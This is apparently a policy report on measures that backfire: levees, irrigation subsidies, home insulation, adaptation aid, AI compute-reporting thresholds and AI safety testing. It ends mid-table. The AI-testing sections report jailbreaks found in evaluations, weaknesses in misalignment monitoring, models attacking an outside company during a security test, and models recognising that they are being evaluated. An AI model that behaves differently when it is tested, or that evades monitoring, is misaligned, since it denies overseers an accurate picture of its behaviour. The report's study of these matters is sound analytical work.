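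The best reason for optimism comes from Europe. Paprotny, Vousdoukas and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,729 floods between 1950 and 2020. Far more people and property were exposed to floods by the end of the period, but better risk management had made them less vulnerable, which largely offset the growth. A country can therefore build on flood plains for 70 years without total damage growing to match. The analysis covers all kinds of protection, so it doesn't rule out that levees attract building.

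Levees also did well in American insurance data. Of the measures compared in *The Hidden Value of Soft Infrastructure for Urban Flood Adaptation* (2026), they cut losses in metropolitan areas the most, by up to $20,000 per policyholder. Because that figure is per policyholder, it leaves out the extra houses a levee attracts and people who cancelled their policies. Among the measures that needed no construction, flood warnings and individual advice to householders worked best. Both make people more aware of the danger, so they complement a levee well.

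#### Whether governments could have prevented it

A government could build the levee and forbid new houses behind it, but people may not believe the ban will last. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott used this example in 1977. If people expect the government to protect any houses that exist, they will build on the flood plain, and the government will then find it worthwhile to protect them.

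Ouazad and Kahn (2025) simulated the problem for St Louis, Missouri, in *Time Consistent Infrastructure Investments*. A government that could bind its successors would build levees and let them gradually wear out, so that people did not count on them forever. Without that power, it would build a substantially larger system and draw three to four times as many people into the flood plain. These are results from a model, and a mayor seems unlikely to announce that a levee will be left to decay. A more practical result is that it is better to protect districts that are already crowded than sparsely settled land at the edge of the city, where a levee encourages sprawl.

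Ding, Lin and colleagues think that American flood plain regulation may have gradually reversed the levee effect. But rules based on a line on a map can create a similar problem. ASFPM's *How the ‘Safe Development Paradox’ Shapes Risky Floodplain Growth* describes research on more than 2,300 counties, which found that official flood maps encouraged building immediately outside the high-risk zone. As much as 24% of all development was within 250 metres of the zone. Floods can cross its boundary, so even a map meant only to inform people can create false security.

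### Irrigation that saves water on the farm but not in the aquifer

Farmers take about 70% of the water that people withdraw from rivers and aquifers. To free some of it for cities and wildlife, governments subsidise sprinklers, drip pipes and other equipment that delivers more of the water to the crop. The farmer gets a better harvest from each litre whether or not the climate becomes drier, so the subsidy looks like a no-regret measure.

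The water a crop doesn't use often isn't lost, however. Much of it soaks into the ground or runs back to the river, where somebody else can use it. What matters to the other users is how much never comes back:

*water depleted = water withdrawn − water returned*

In this invented example, a farm withdraws 100 units of water. Its crops consume 60, and the other 40 return to the aquifer. After an upgrade, the farmer withdraws 90 units and the crops consume 80.

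| | Before the upgrade | After, with more crops | After, with the same crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn | 100 | 90 | 67.5 |
| Consumed by crops | 60 | 80 | 60 |
| Returned to the aquifer | 40 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Depleted | 60 | 80 | 60 |

An official who metered only the pump would report a 10% saving, while the aquifer lost a third more water than before. The equipment works as its makers claim, since the crops now consume 89% of the pumped water instead of 60%, but the farmer has used the improvement to water more land or grow crops that need more water.

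In the last column, the farmer grows the same crops and withdraws a third less water, but depletion stays at 60 because the amount of water that returns falls by just as much. The upgrade saves water for other people only if it reduces a real loss, such as evaporation from an open canal or drainage into a salty aquifer that nobody can use.

In *The paradox of irrigation efficiency* (2018), Grafton, Williams and colleagues report that greater efficiency "rarely" makes more water available to the public, and that scientists have long known this. They blame officials' failure to account for water across a whole river basin and to anticipate how farmers would respond to subsidies. In *Does Efficient Irrigation Technology Lead to Reduced Groundwater Extraction?* (2014), Lisa Pfeiffer and Cynthia Lin report such a response in Kansas, where farmers who converted to more efficient sprinklers pumped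 more groundwater, partly because they switched to crops that need more water.

Better design could prevent most of the harm. Grafton and colleagues recommend measuring the whole water balance, capping extractions, and studying uncertainties, trade-offs and farmers' incentives. Grafton, Perry and Williams warn in *Confronting the paradox of irrigation efficiency* that without these steps, irrigation upgrades can reduce both stream flows and the water that refills aquifers, seriously harming other users. In Open Forum's *More efficient irrigation doesn’t help the environment*, an Australian expert similarly asked regulators in the Murray–Darling river basin to monitor the water returning to the ground as well as the water taken out.

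In the example, a cap of 90 would allow depletion to rise to 80, and a cap of 67.5 would only return it to 60. Leaving more water in the aquifer would require an even lower cap. Farmers would then lose the extra harvest that made the subsidy popular, so a policy that saves water is harder to sell than the subsidy alone.

The same calculation applies to repairing leaking pipes. If the leaks refill an aquifer that the city pumps, fixing them saves less water than the company's meters indicate. The company still avoids paying to pump and treat the same water twice, which may be reason enough to fix the leaks.

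### Home insulation that saved less than forecast

Economists and engineers have argued for decades that insulating homes pays for itself. Most of the evidence came from engineering models, which use a building's features to estimate savings, rather than from the bills people paid afterwards.

In *Do Energy Efficiency Investments Deliver?* (2018), Meredith Fowlie, Michael Greenstone and Catherine Wolfram tested the claim on the Weatherization Assistance Program, a US federal programme that pays for insulation, draught-proofing and new furnaces in low-income households' homes. The work cost about $5,000 per home, and the household paid nothing.

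The economists could not fairly refuse the programme to eligible families, so they randomised encouragement instead. From a sample of about 30,000 households in Michigan, they picked roughly a quarter at random and gave them home visits, telephone calls and help with the forms. The work was free and its benefit supposedly certain, but only about 6% of these households had it done, compared with less than 1% of the rest. The campaign cost more than $1,000 for each home it added.

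Because chance decided who received the encouragement, the two groups should otherwise have been alike. The economists could therefore work out the effect on the homes that joined because of it:

*effect per home = difference in average energy use ÷ difference in participation*

Suppose, with invented figures, that the encouraged group used 0.75% less energy on average and had a participation rate 5 percentage points higher. Dividing 0.75% by 0.05 gives a saving of 15% per home. The method assumes that the visits and calls did not themselves reduce energy use.

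The work cut energy use by 10% to 20%, but the models had predicted more than three times the actual saving. The work cost about twice the value of the energy saved, whereas the predicted savings would have been worth about one and a half times the cost. Even with the benefit of lower emissions included, the average return was about −7.8% a year. The economists found no evidence of significantly higher indoor temperatures, which counts against the popular explanation that such shortfalls occur because people keep their homes warmer once heating is cheaper.

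#### How far the Michigan result applies elsewhere

The trial covered one programme in one state, and its most reliable estimate is for people who joined only after a lot of persuasion. Their homes may have offered smaller savings than those of keener applicants. Fowlie and colleagues got similar results from a separate comparison among households that had applied to the programme. That comparison was not randomised, but it makes the objection less convincing.

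A more serious dispute is over which benefits to count. The calculation left out possible improvements to health and safety, which matter to people in cold or damp homes. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's national evaluation of the same programme found that energy savings exceeded the cost of the measures that produced them, and that health and other household benefits added much more. It covered far more of the country but did not use random assignment. People who value the programme mainly as help for poor families could reasonably support it on either set of figures, but those who support it because it pays for itself in lower bills have much less reason to be confident.

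Work in Illinois suggests that better design would have reduced the shortfall. *Decomposing the Wedge between Projected and Realized Returns in Energy Efficiency Programs* (Christensen, Francisco and colleagues, 2023) attributes up to 41% of the shortfall there to errors in the engineering models, mainly because they exaggerated the benefit of wall insulation. Differences in workmanship explained another 43%, and changes in residents' behaviour only 6%. A programme could therefore correct its models against real bills, inspect the work and start with the homes that have the most to gain. Insulation could still be no-regret for those homes even if it loses money on average.

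### Benefits for the better off and harm for the neighbours

Barrett's 2014 study of 27 donors to Malawi, which Eriksen and colleagues review, compared where adaptation money went with where people needed it. The areas of highest need received proportionately less, and the poorest received the least, although several donors had promised to put the most vulnerable first. Donors preferred places that were easy to reach, where they already had projects and where local organisations could absorb the money.

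The poorest people in Malawi were no worse off than they would have been without the money, and a project in a village with a road may achieve more per dollar than one in a village without. But donors who justify their spending by the needs of the poorest should not choose projects by convenience. They could have allocated money by a published measure of need and budgeted for the extra cost of reaching remote areas, though this would probably have meant slower results.

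Outside money can also displace better local projects. Murtinho and colleagues examined 111 rural water associations in Colombia, where municipal officials decided how to distribute funding for water scarcity. They often allocated it according to political connections, and regions with severe shortages received less than some that had hardly suffered. Projects imposed from above crowded out the associations' own projects, which were more effective.

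Flood protection in the United States has also benefited people unequally. Ouazad and Kahn found that the neighbourhoods that got levees after the Flood Control Act of 1936 started with lower house prices and more minority residents than others nearby. By 1960 the levees had raised average house values by about 15% compared with unprotected neighbourhoods in the same county. As prices rose, the Black share of the population fell, by 2.6 percentage points by 2010 on one estimate and by more on others. Existing owners gained from the higher prices, while tenants and later buyers had to pay for the protection.

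#### Waterlogging behind Bangladesh's embankments

The harm is more direct when protection traps water. In the 1960s and 1970s the government enclosed much of Bangladesh's low south-western coast in embankments, to keep salt water off the fields and increase the rice harvest. This worked for some years. But the tides had also spread silt over the land, and the embankments now kept that silt in the rivers. The river beds rose while the enclosed land sank, until heavy rain could no longer drain away and some fields stayed under water for months.

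*Flood risk of natural and embanked landscapes on the Ganges–Brahmaputra tidal delta plain* (Auerbach and colleagues, 2015) found that land enclosed by embankments had lost between 1 and 1.5 metres of height, while the neighbouring mangrove forest, still open to the tides, had stayed comparatively stable. Rising seas would have affected both, so the embankments are a much better explanation for the loss. An evaluation in the first few years would have missed the problem.

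Flood control also hurt people whose losses would not appear in harvest figures. Schipper's *Maladaptation* cites research on poor, landless Bangladeshi women who had gathered food and things to sell on flooded land. When the floods stopped, they lost both, and they owned no fields that might have benefited from the protection.

Some residents eventually cut the embankments to let the tide and its silt back in. Engineers later adopted the method as tidal river management, which means flooding one low area for several years so that silt raises it, then moving on to the next. It can work, but farmland is out of use while it is flooded, so the method depends on paying the owners properly and on time. Planners could have avoided some of the damage by designing openings for silt from the start, but they would have needed to study the whole delta instead of the fields behind each embankment.

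#### Harm that moves along a river or coast

Other projects have pushed water towards neighbouring land. Schipper describes seawalls in Fiji that kept storm water from draining and changed where sediment settled, which left people elsewhere on the coast more exposed. *Addressing the risk of maladaptation to climate change* (Magnan, Schipper and colleagues, 2016) gives a smaller example from Nepal. During a drought in 2010, farmers dug ponds in a dry riverbed to water their crops. When the rain returned, the river took a different course and flooded land it had not reached before.

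Neighbours may also respond by raising their own levees. After the Mississippi flood of 1993, the counties that had flooded raised their levees, according to preliminary results in *Flood Your Neighbors*. If a higher levee sends more water to the next county, that county has a reason to build higher too, and both can spend heavily without becoming safer. In an invented example, a levee gives one county a net benefit of 10 but does 12 of damage to the next. The first county would call the levee no-regret, even though the two counties together would lose 2. An authority responsible for the whole river would have a reason to refuse permission or require compensation.

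### Questions to ask of any policy

In most of these cases, planners could have noticed the problem earlier if someone had collected the right evidence. The table lists a question each failure suggests and the evidence that would help answer it.

| What went wrong | Question to ask | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Levees drew people onto flood plains | If people feel safer, will they take on more risk, and can anyone stop them? | Building, insurance and preparedness before and after, compared with similar places that had no levee |
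| Efficient irrigation cut withdrawals while depletion rose | Can the official measure improve while the problem gets worse? | A full account of the thing that matters, including what people do with the savings |
| Insulation saved less than a third of the energy forecast | Has anyone measured the benefit, or only predicted it? | A randomised or staged trial that counts all the costs |
| Adaptation money bypassed the neediest parts of Malawi | Do the benefits reach the people used to justify the policy? | Spending compared with need, place by place |
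| Embankments trapped water and levees sent it next door | Who could be worse off, including outside the project and years later? | Losses counted across the whole river or coast, and repeated checks over decades |

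## Reporting of training compute: its cost and how long it stays useful

A requirement to report training compute costs large companies little, but training compute is becoming a less reliable guide to what a model can do. Officials who measure only how much water a farmer pumps have a similar problem, because pumping can fall, even when measured accurately, while the aquifer's net loss of water grows.

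### How a compute threshold works

A language model learns from text split into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Training adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. For each token, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction, then about twice as much work to calculate how the parameters should change. That makes six operations, which gives the usual approximation:

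*training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens*

Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

*6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations*

This is almost four times the European Union's threshold of 10^25 but well below the 10^26 threshold in California and New York. Trained on the same amount of text, a model would need about 1.07 trillion parameters to reach 10^26.

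Whether a company near a threshold had to report could depend on how it counted operations. Counting a multiplication and the addition after it as one operation would halve the total, so the Commerce Department's proposed rule specified that they count as two.

### The duties since 2023

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to collect information about "dual-use foundation models", meaning general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public health. The order set a threshold of 10^26 training operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. It also covered clusters of linked machines that could perform 10^20 operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about twelve days, but a month is more realistic because real training runs use well under full capacity.

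The department sent companies a compulsory survey in January 2024. That September, it proposed making the reports regular (Federal Register, 2024). An American company that planned to cross the training threshold within six months would have had to notify the department by email every quarter. The department would then have asked about the training, the company's security, who held the finished model and how the model performed in safety tests. The company would have had 30 days to answer, 14 to correct an incomplete answer and seven to clarify anything unclear.

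In *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, Bullock (2024) expected the reporting requirements to last unless the next administration scrapped them. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, and the Commerce Department abandoned the rule before it took effect.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if it considers the model just as risky.

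California's law is *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, and New York's is the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 while complaining that it lacked "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed the final version, which is much closer to California's law.

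| Rule | Threshold | What companies must tell officials | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed US rule | 10^26 | Large training runs and clusters, then answers to questions | Abandoned |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | That a model has crossed or will cross the threshold; technical details, including compute, on request | Duties began in August 2025; the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026 |
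| SB 53 | 10^26, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Serious safety incidents; large developers also summarise risks from using their models internally | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | Same as SB 53 | Much the same, plus who owns and runs each large developer | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Neither state law expressly requires a company to report its training compute, but both use the figure to decide which companies must publish safety documents and report incidents. Of the four rules, only the EU's now makes companies give officials the number. Experience with the American laws can therefore show how well compute works for choosing whom to regulate, but it can show little about what officials could learn from collecting the figure.

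### What the reports would cost

Winter and Bullock describe only the first step of complying with the federal rule, in which about five companies each send an email every few months. The Commerce Department expected compliance to take 5,000 hours a year in total, and thought at most 15 companies had crossed its thresholds. That is about 333 hours per company if 15 share the work, or 1,000 hours, about half of one employee's working year, if five do.

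Industry groups thought even this was too low. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) told the department that 333 hours "vastly underestimates" the work. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) reached a similar conclusion after surveying its members. It said the reports would need lawyers as well as staff who run the computers, build and test the models, and forecast customers' demand. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) worried about the burden on start-ups. All three groups represent companies that would prefer less reporting, and none gave its own estimate of the hours.

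If reporting took ten times as long as the department estimated, it would take 50,000 hours a year. At an assumed $200 an hour, that would cost $10 million a year, or about $670,000 for each of 15 companies. For a company with $500 million in revenue, that is 0.13% of revenue. The cost would therefore still be low for large companies even if the department's estimate was badly wrong.

The cost could have grown, though, because the department's questions "may not be limited to" the topics in the rule, and some supporters wanted it to ask more. The Future of Life Institute (2024), which campaigns on extreme risks from technology, asked for broader reports and for any unforeseen behaviour to be reported within a week. In its *Response to BIS AI Reporting Requirements RFC* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which considers the danger from AI very high, asked for extra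 reports when something significant and unexpected happened. SIIA warned that too much data could make the reports less useful to officials.

Companies that would have had to report were less hostile to the rule than their trade groups were. According to Bullock, Anthropic asked for two reports a year instead of four and more time to answer questions. OpenAI wanted standard questions and limits on how the government used the answers. Both companies' requests would have made the rule cheaper to comply with without defeating its purpose.

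#### Keeping the information safe

The reports would have described where the largest clusters were, how companies protected their models and which dangerous abilities testers had found. A foreign intelligence service would value this information. SIIA objected to sending the reports by email, even in encrypted attachments, because companies often send the password in a separate message to the same inbox, where a hacker could find both. SIIA suggested a secure government portal instead. CCIA wanted the department to publish its security procedures and collect no more information than it needed.

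A leak could easily cost more than the paperwork. If, to use invented figures, a leak would do $500 million of damage and had a 1% chance of happening each year, its expected cost would be $5 million a year. The department's 5,000 hours would cost $1 million at $200 an hour. Winter and Bullock stress secure handling, but their comparison with an email leaves out the cost of a leak.

#### Fees and conflicting definitions

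New York will charge large developers for the cost of running its new AI office, on top of what they spend on compliance. Costs could also rise if states define covered companies differently. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* describes a Michigan bill that sets its threshold by spending rather than compute, covering any company that has spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model. A company facing several such laws would have to keep separate accounts for each, though California and New York have avoided this by adopting the same threshold.

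### The objection to emergency powers

The Commerce Department based its rule on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president gather information about industries that support national defence. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian group, called this "an inappropriate use of emergency powers". It argued that AI was not an emergency and that the reports would continue indefinitely.

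Bullock replied that the act defines national defence broadly enough to include critical infrastructure, and that presidents of both parties have used it for other purposes, such as supplying California with natural gas during the energy crisis of 2000–2001. He conceded that the government had mostly used the relevant section for one-off studies, and that critics could reasonably call the new use bad policy even if it was legal.

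Congress could remove the objection by authorising the reports itself, as the Center for AI Policy urged in its *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024). Otherwise, the precedent should be counted as a drawback, because it could outlast the rule. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to invoke the same act against Anthropic, and although it did not follow through, the threat makes the worry harder to dismiss. The rule also relied on an executive order, so a new president could easily abolish it, which limits how long the reporting can stay useful.

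### Why compute is becoming a worse guide

Training-compute thresholds go out of date in two ways. As computing gets cheaper, companies far behind the leaders begin to cross them. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warns that California's law could come to cover more developers for this reason. Developers also learn to train more capable models with the same amount of compute, so some powerful models stay below the threshold.

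The second problem is that the compute needed for a given level of performance is falling quickly. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that it halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Dario Amodei guessed in January 2025 that it was falling fourfold each year. An ability that takes 10^26 operations to produce today would take 10^25 in about 27 months at the first rate, or in about 20 months at the second.

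A model can also get better results after training by using more compute on each answer. Since late 2024, companies have released models that write a long chain of reasoning before they reply. Producing one token takes about two operations per parameter. If a model with 100 billion parameters writes 10,000 tokens instead of 500, it uses about 2 × 10^15 operations instead of 10^14. It may solve a problem it would otherwise have got wrong, but its training compute is the same.

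Distillation, training one model on another's answers, lets a developer benefit from compute someone else paid for. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models for this purpose. According to JD Supra, the version of New York's RAISE Act that Hochul signed in December 2025 covered models distilled from frontier models with compute costs above $5 million for the distillation. The definition in the final version has no such clause.

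Later changes to a model are difficult to cover too. California and New York add the compute from a developer's own fine-tuning to the total for the original training. But a company that alters somebody else's model seems to fall outside both states' definitions if it uses little compute itself, even when the alteration removes safeguards. The European Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies a model as a new developer if the modification takes more than a third of the original compute, but removing safeguards usually takes far less.

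### What DeepSeek showed

Hodan Omaar warned in October 2024, in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, that compute thresholds could miss high-performing models. Three months later, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that rivalled the best American ones. Its base model, V3, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

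*6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations*

V3's training compute was a third of the EU's threshold, a thirtieth of California's and less than a tenth of the compute used to train Llama 3.1. V3 nevertheless beat Llama 3.1 on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests. DeepSeek later put the cost of the extra training that produced R1 at $294,000, about 5% of its figure for V3. R1 solved 80% of a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 39% for V3. A much smaller model that DeepSeek distilled from R1, with 32 billion parameters, solved 73%.

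The often-quoted cost of under $6 million was the price of renting chips for V3's final training run, at an assumed $2 an hour per chip. DeepSeek said in its technical report that this left out earlier research and experiments. The figure also left out salaries and the full cost of owning the chips. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, estimated that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware during its history. Amodei, who runs a competitor and was arguing for tighter export controls at the time, thought V3 roughly fit the existing trend in costs. OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, in which case OpenAI paid for part of the work.

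These omissions make DeepSeek look cheaper than it was, but they do not justify the compute threshold. A threshold counts only the compute used to train the finished model, so V3 would stay below both thresholds even if failed experiments had raised DeepSeek's total spending to a hundred times its published figure. The larger estimates are a better argument for judging companies by their total spending.

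The proposed American rule also would not have applied to DeepSeek at any threshold, because it covered only American companies and people or organisations in the United States.

Outsiders cannot repeat this calculation for most of the strongest models of 2026, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish their parameter counts or training tokens. This is a good reason for officials to collect the figures. They could then compare compute with test results every year and see how fast the threshold was failing.

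### What compute is still good for

A company knows roughly how much compute it will use before training begins, because it has to reserve the chips and electricity. The proposed rule would therefore have given officials up to six months' notice of a large training run, whereas a test of the finished model comes too late to give any. Clusters are also hard to hide, and officials could check a company's claims, at least roughly, against its chip purchases and electricity use.

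Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools". A compute threshold can be imprecise if it is used only to choose which models to examine further. Suppose, with invented figures, that developers release 1,000 models a year, ten of them dangerous, and a thorough test costs $1 million. Testing every model would cost $1 billion. A threshold that selects 30 models, including eight of the dangerous ones, reduces the cost to $30 million and misses two. If training later takes less compute and six of the ten dangerous models fall below the threshold, testing 30 models still costs $30 million but misses those six.

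Someone therefore needs to check what a first filter misses. Officials could test a random sample of models below the threshold each year and change the rule if too many turned out to be dangerous.

### Better thresholds, company duties and capability triggers

Winter and Bullock expect definitions that use compute alone to become obsolete "fairly quickly" if they are fixed in a statute. The simplest remedy is to let a regulator change the compute threshold. The European Commission can already do this without a new law. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes each year, beginning by 1 January 2027, but the legislature decides whether to adopt them. New York's office can write rules, and from 2028 it must publish an annual report that may recommend changes to the act.

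Changing the compute threshold helps only when stronger models still use more compute than weaker ones. Llama 3.1 took more than eleven times as much compute to train as DeepSeek-V3, so any threshold that covers DeepSeek-V3 also covers Llama 3.1. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that lawmakers be ready to replace compute as the measure, as well as to change the threshold.

Another remedy is to regulate companies instead of individual models. A company that spends heavily on AI would report on all its important work, including distilled models and new reasoning methods, so it would gain nothing by splitting a training run or stopping just below a threshold. This approach would miss a small team that builds something powerful cheaply. It could also miss a laboratory with rich investors and no product if the financial test is revenue. SB 53 combines such a test with its compute threshold,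 so that laboratory would avoid the heavier duties, but a test of research spending would cover it.

Capability triggers are the most closely tied to the danger. A duty would begin when a model could, for instance, help a novice make a biological weapon, however little compute was used to train it. The 2023 executive order defined dual-use models partly in this way, but the Commerce Department's working test was the number of operations. Somebody has to build and test a model before a capability trigger can apply, and a developer that wants to avoid the duty has a reason not to test thoroughly. Capability triggers also do badly on all three criteria in SB 53, which directs the Department of Technology to favour definitions that are simple, that companies can apply before training and that outsiders can verify.

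| Approach | What it handles well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustable compute threshold | Cheaper chips; early notice of large training runs | Efficient models that use less compute than weaker ones |
| Duties on companies | Distillation, reasoning methods and internal models at big companies | Small teams and foreign developers |
| Capability triggers | Dangerous models of any size | Anything that nobody has tested, or has tested badly |

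Combining the three criteria for reporting would work better than using any one alone. Companies with large research budgets would report regularly, a compute threshold would give notice of unusually large runs, and test results could require a smaller developer to report. This would take more work to administer than a quarterly email, but the extra work would go to the cases the compute threshold handles worst.

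### What reporting is worth under each view of the risk

Someone who thinks the risk of an AI catastrophe is small should expect compute reporting to cost slightly more than it is worth. The Commerce Department wanted the information partly to find out whether the defence industry could rely on American AI models, which is useful to know even if no catastrophe happens. But a survey every few years, like the one in January 2024, would provide much of that benefit for less money. On this view reporting is low-regret at best, and anyone who also distrusts the government with emergency powers will expect a larger net loss.

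For someone who thinks the risk is moderate, whether reporting is worthwhile depends on how much it costs. Suppose that person expects a one-in-1,000 chance each year of an AI disaster costing $100 billion, or $100 million a year on average. If reporting costs $1 million a year, it has to prevent 1% of that harm to pay for itself, which is plausible if officials read the reports and can act on them. If it costs $10 million, it has to prevent 10%, which is a lot to expect from advance notice alone. This person should therefore prefer one or two reports a year, as the companies requested, and a yearly review of who has to send them.

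Someone who thinks the risk is high would consider even $10 million trivial and worry mainly about the models that reporting misses. Reports on clusters should stay useful longer than reports on training runs, because a government that wanted to slow AI development would need to know where the machines were, however efficient the models running on them had become. Training reports are still worth having on this view, as long as officials don't treat a quarter with few or no reports as evidence that nobody is building anything dangerous.

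## Safety evaluations: lower risk, false comfort and accidents during testing

Officials can learn from compute reports that a powerful model may be coming, but somebody has to test the model to find out what it can do and how it behaves. Both camps behind the Asterisk statement want independent testing, which makes sense on any view of AI risk. Tests find ordinary faults before customers do if AI is an ordinary technology, and may give the last warning before an accident if it is much more dangerous. Like inspecting the ladder in Savage's example, testing a model helps people who are uncertain about it and would act on the result.

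Testing an AI model is itself risky. In July 2026, models taking a security test attacked a company that had no part in it.

### Releases that tests delayed or changed

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than its earlier models, because its tests could no longer rule out that the model would help a novice make a biological weapon. In one such test, called an uplift trial, some people attempt part of a dangerous task with the model's help and others without it. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei telling a critic that the company has strong biological safeguards "because we've seen concerning results in bio uplift trials". Amodei also counts the delayed release of a model called Mythos among the safety measures that cost Anthropic money.

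OpenAI postponed its gpt-oss models in July 2025 to run more safety tests. These were open models, so OpenAI could not withdraw them if it found a problem after release. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recommended changes to the experiments, and METR's *Updates* page records that OpenAI followed up. The tests delayed the models by weeks but did not prevent their release that August.

Tests have also helped companies repair safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tests leading models before and after release, and the UK government says companies use its findings to strengthen their protections. In one series of tests, its staff looked for a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules. According to the UK government, finding one took minutes with one generation of models and several hours with a later one, roughly 40 times as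 long. Every system the institute tested still had some weakness. The institute probably deserves some credit for the improvement, but not all of it, because companies have their own reasons to fix jailbreaks.

These benefits don't depend on believing in superintelligence, and testing costs little compared with the accidents it might prevent. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, for all its work, not only testing. A 1% chance of preventing a $10 billion accident would be worth $100 million.

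The evidence that test results change decisions is weaker than it looks, though, because most of it comes from the companies. Mowshowitz thinks other considerations forced Anthropic's decisions in several of the cases on Amodei's list. Nobody has counted the tests that had alarming results but changed no decisions. Nathan Calvin, the critic Amodei was answering, also complained that the latest version of Anthropic's safety policy dropped the company's promise to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about the risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary flexibility. The flexibility may be necessary, but a test is less useful if the company waits until it has seen the result to decide whether it matters.

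### When a pass becomes permission

A levee can leave people with more to lose because they build behind it. Passing a safety test could have the same effect if it leads a company to release a model more widely or give it more important work.

Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and a test catches half of the dangerous ones. If the company releases each model that passes to a million people, as it would have done without the test, testing halves the expected harm. If a pass persuades the company to release the model to two million people instead, the expected harm is the same as with no test, and at five million it is two and a half times as high. The benefits would grow as well, so the wider release might still be worthwhile. But nobody could call the test no-regret without knowing how much it widened the release.

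Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gives some idea of how much confidence a passed evaluation justifies. It uses several claims to argue that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their makers didn't intend. The models probably don't have strong abilities that they could hide, and the expected harm from known misbehaviour is low. Severe misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely, partly because of experience with earlier models and partly because the company's tests didn't find any. If there were any, safeguards would have a reasonable chance of preventing a disaster.

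Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed that argument for METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk as of July 2026 was low. But they thought so mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave much less credit to the safeguards or to alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

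Anthropic could have vetoed the review and did not ask for any redactions, which is to its credit. The review was also fairly light and based only on the internal version of the report. Even so, it changes how readers should interpret the word "low". A town that stayed dry because the river never rose has learned little about its levee. If a model is safe mainly because it isn't capable enough to do serious damage, its developer needs a new safety argument for the next model, and companies now release new models every few months.

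This argument showed signs of weakening in 2026. Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Its best tests of whether models can automate AI research had saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the top for the tests to distinguish a capable model from a much more capable one. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was low. In November, METR accepted in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

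The August report also disclosed that for eleven months Anthropic had overlooked a gap in its classifiers, programs that screen for dangerous requests. During that time, anyone who relied on the classifiers was more confident than they should have been.

It is harder to show whether "low" ratings make people careless. Amodei called for a global slowdown within weeks of a report that rated the risk from Anthropic's models as low, so the rating did not reassure him much. But the company was relying on its models more and more. Calvin's list noted that Claude "leads" 26% of AI development tasks, which Amodei treated as ordinary business. Anthropic would have had strong commercial reasons to rely on them more whatever its tests showed. Researchers would need to know what the company would have done with a model that failed to see the effect of a pass, and companies rarely publish that in advance.

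### Models that recognise a test

Early in 2025, evaluation awareness was still a minor issue. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed awareness of being tested only 1–2% of the time, but that the rate had reached 20.6% in some experimental models. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites UK AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but mentioned this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%.

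UK AISI published its newest results on 2 December 2026 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96% of runs of one test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading it, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

These percentages measure different things, so they don't form a single rising line.

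| Model | What the researchers measured | Result |
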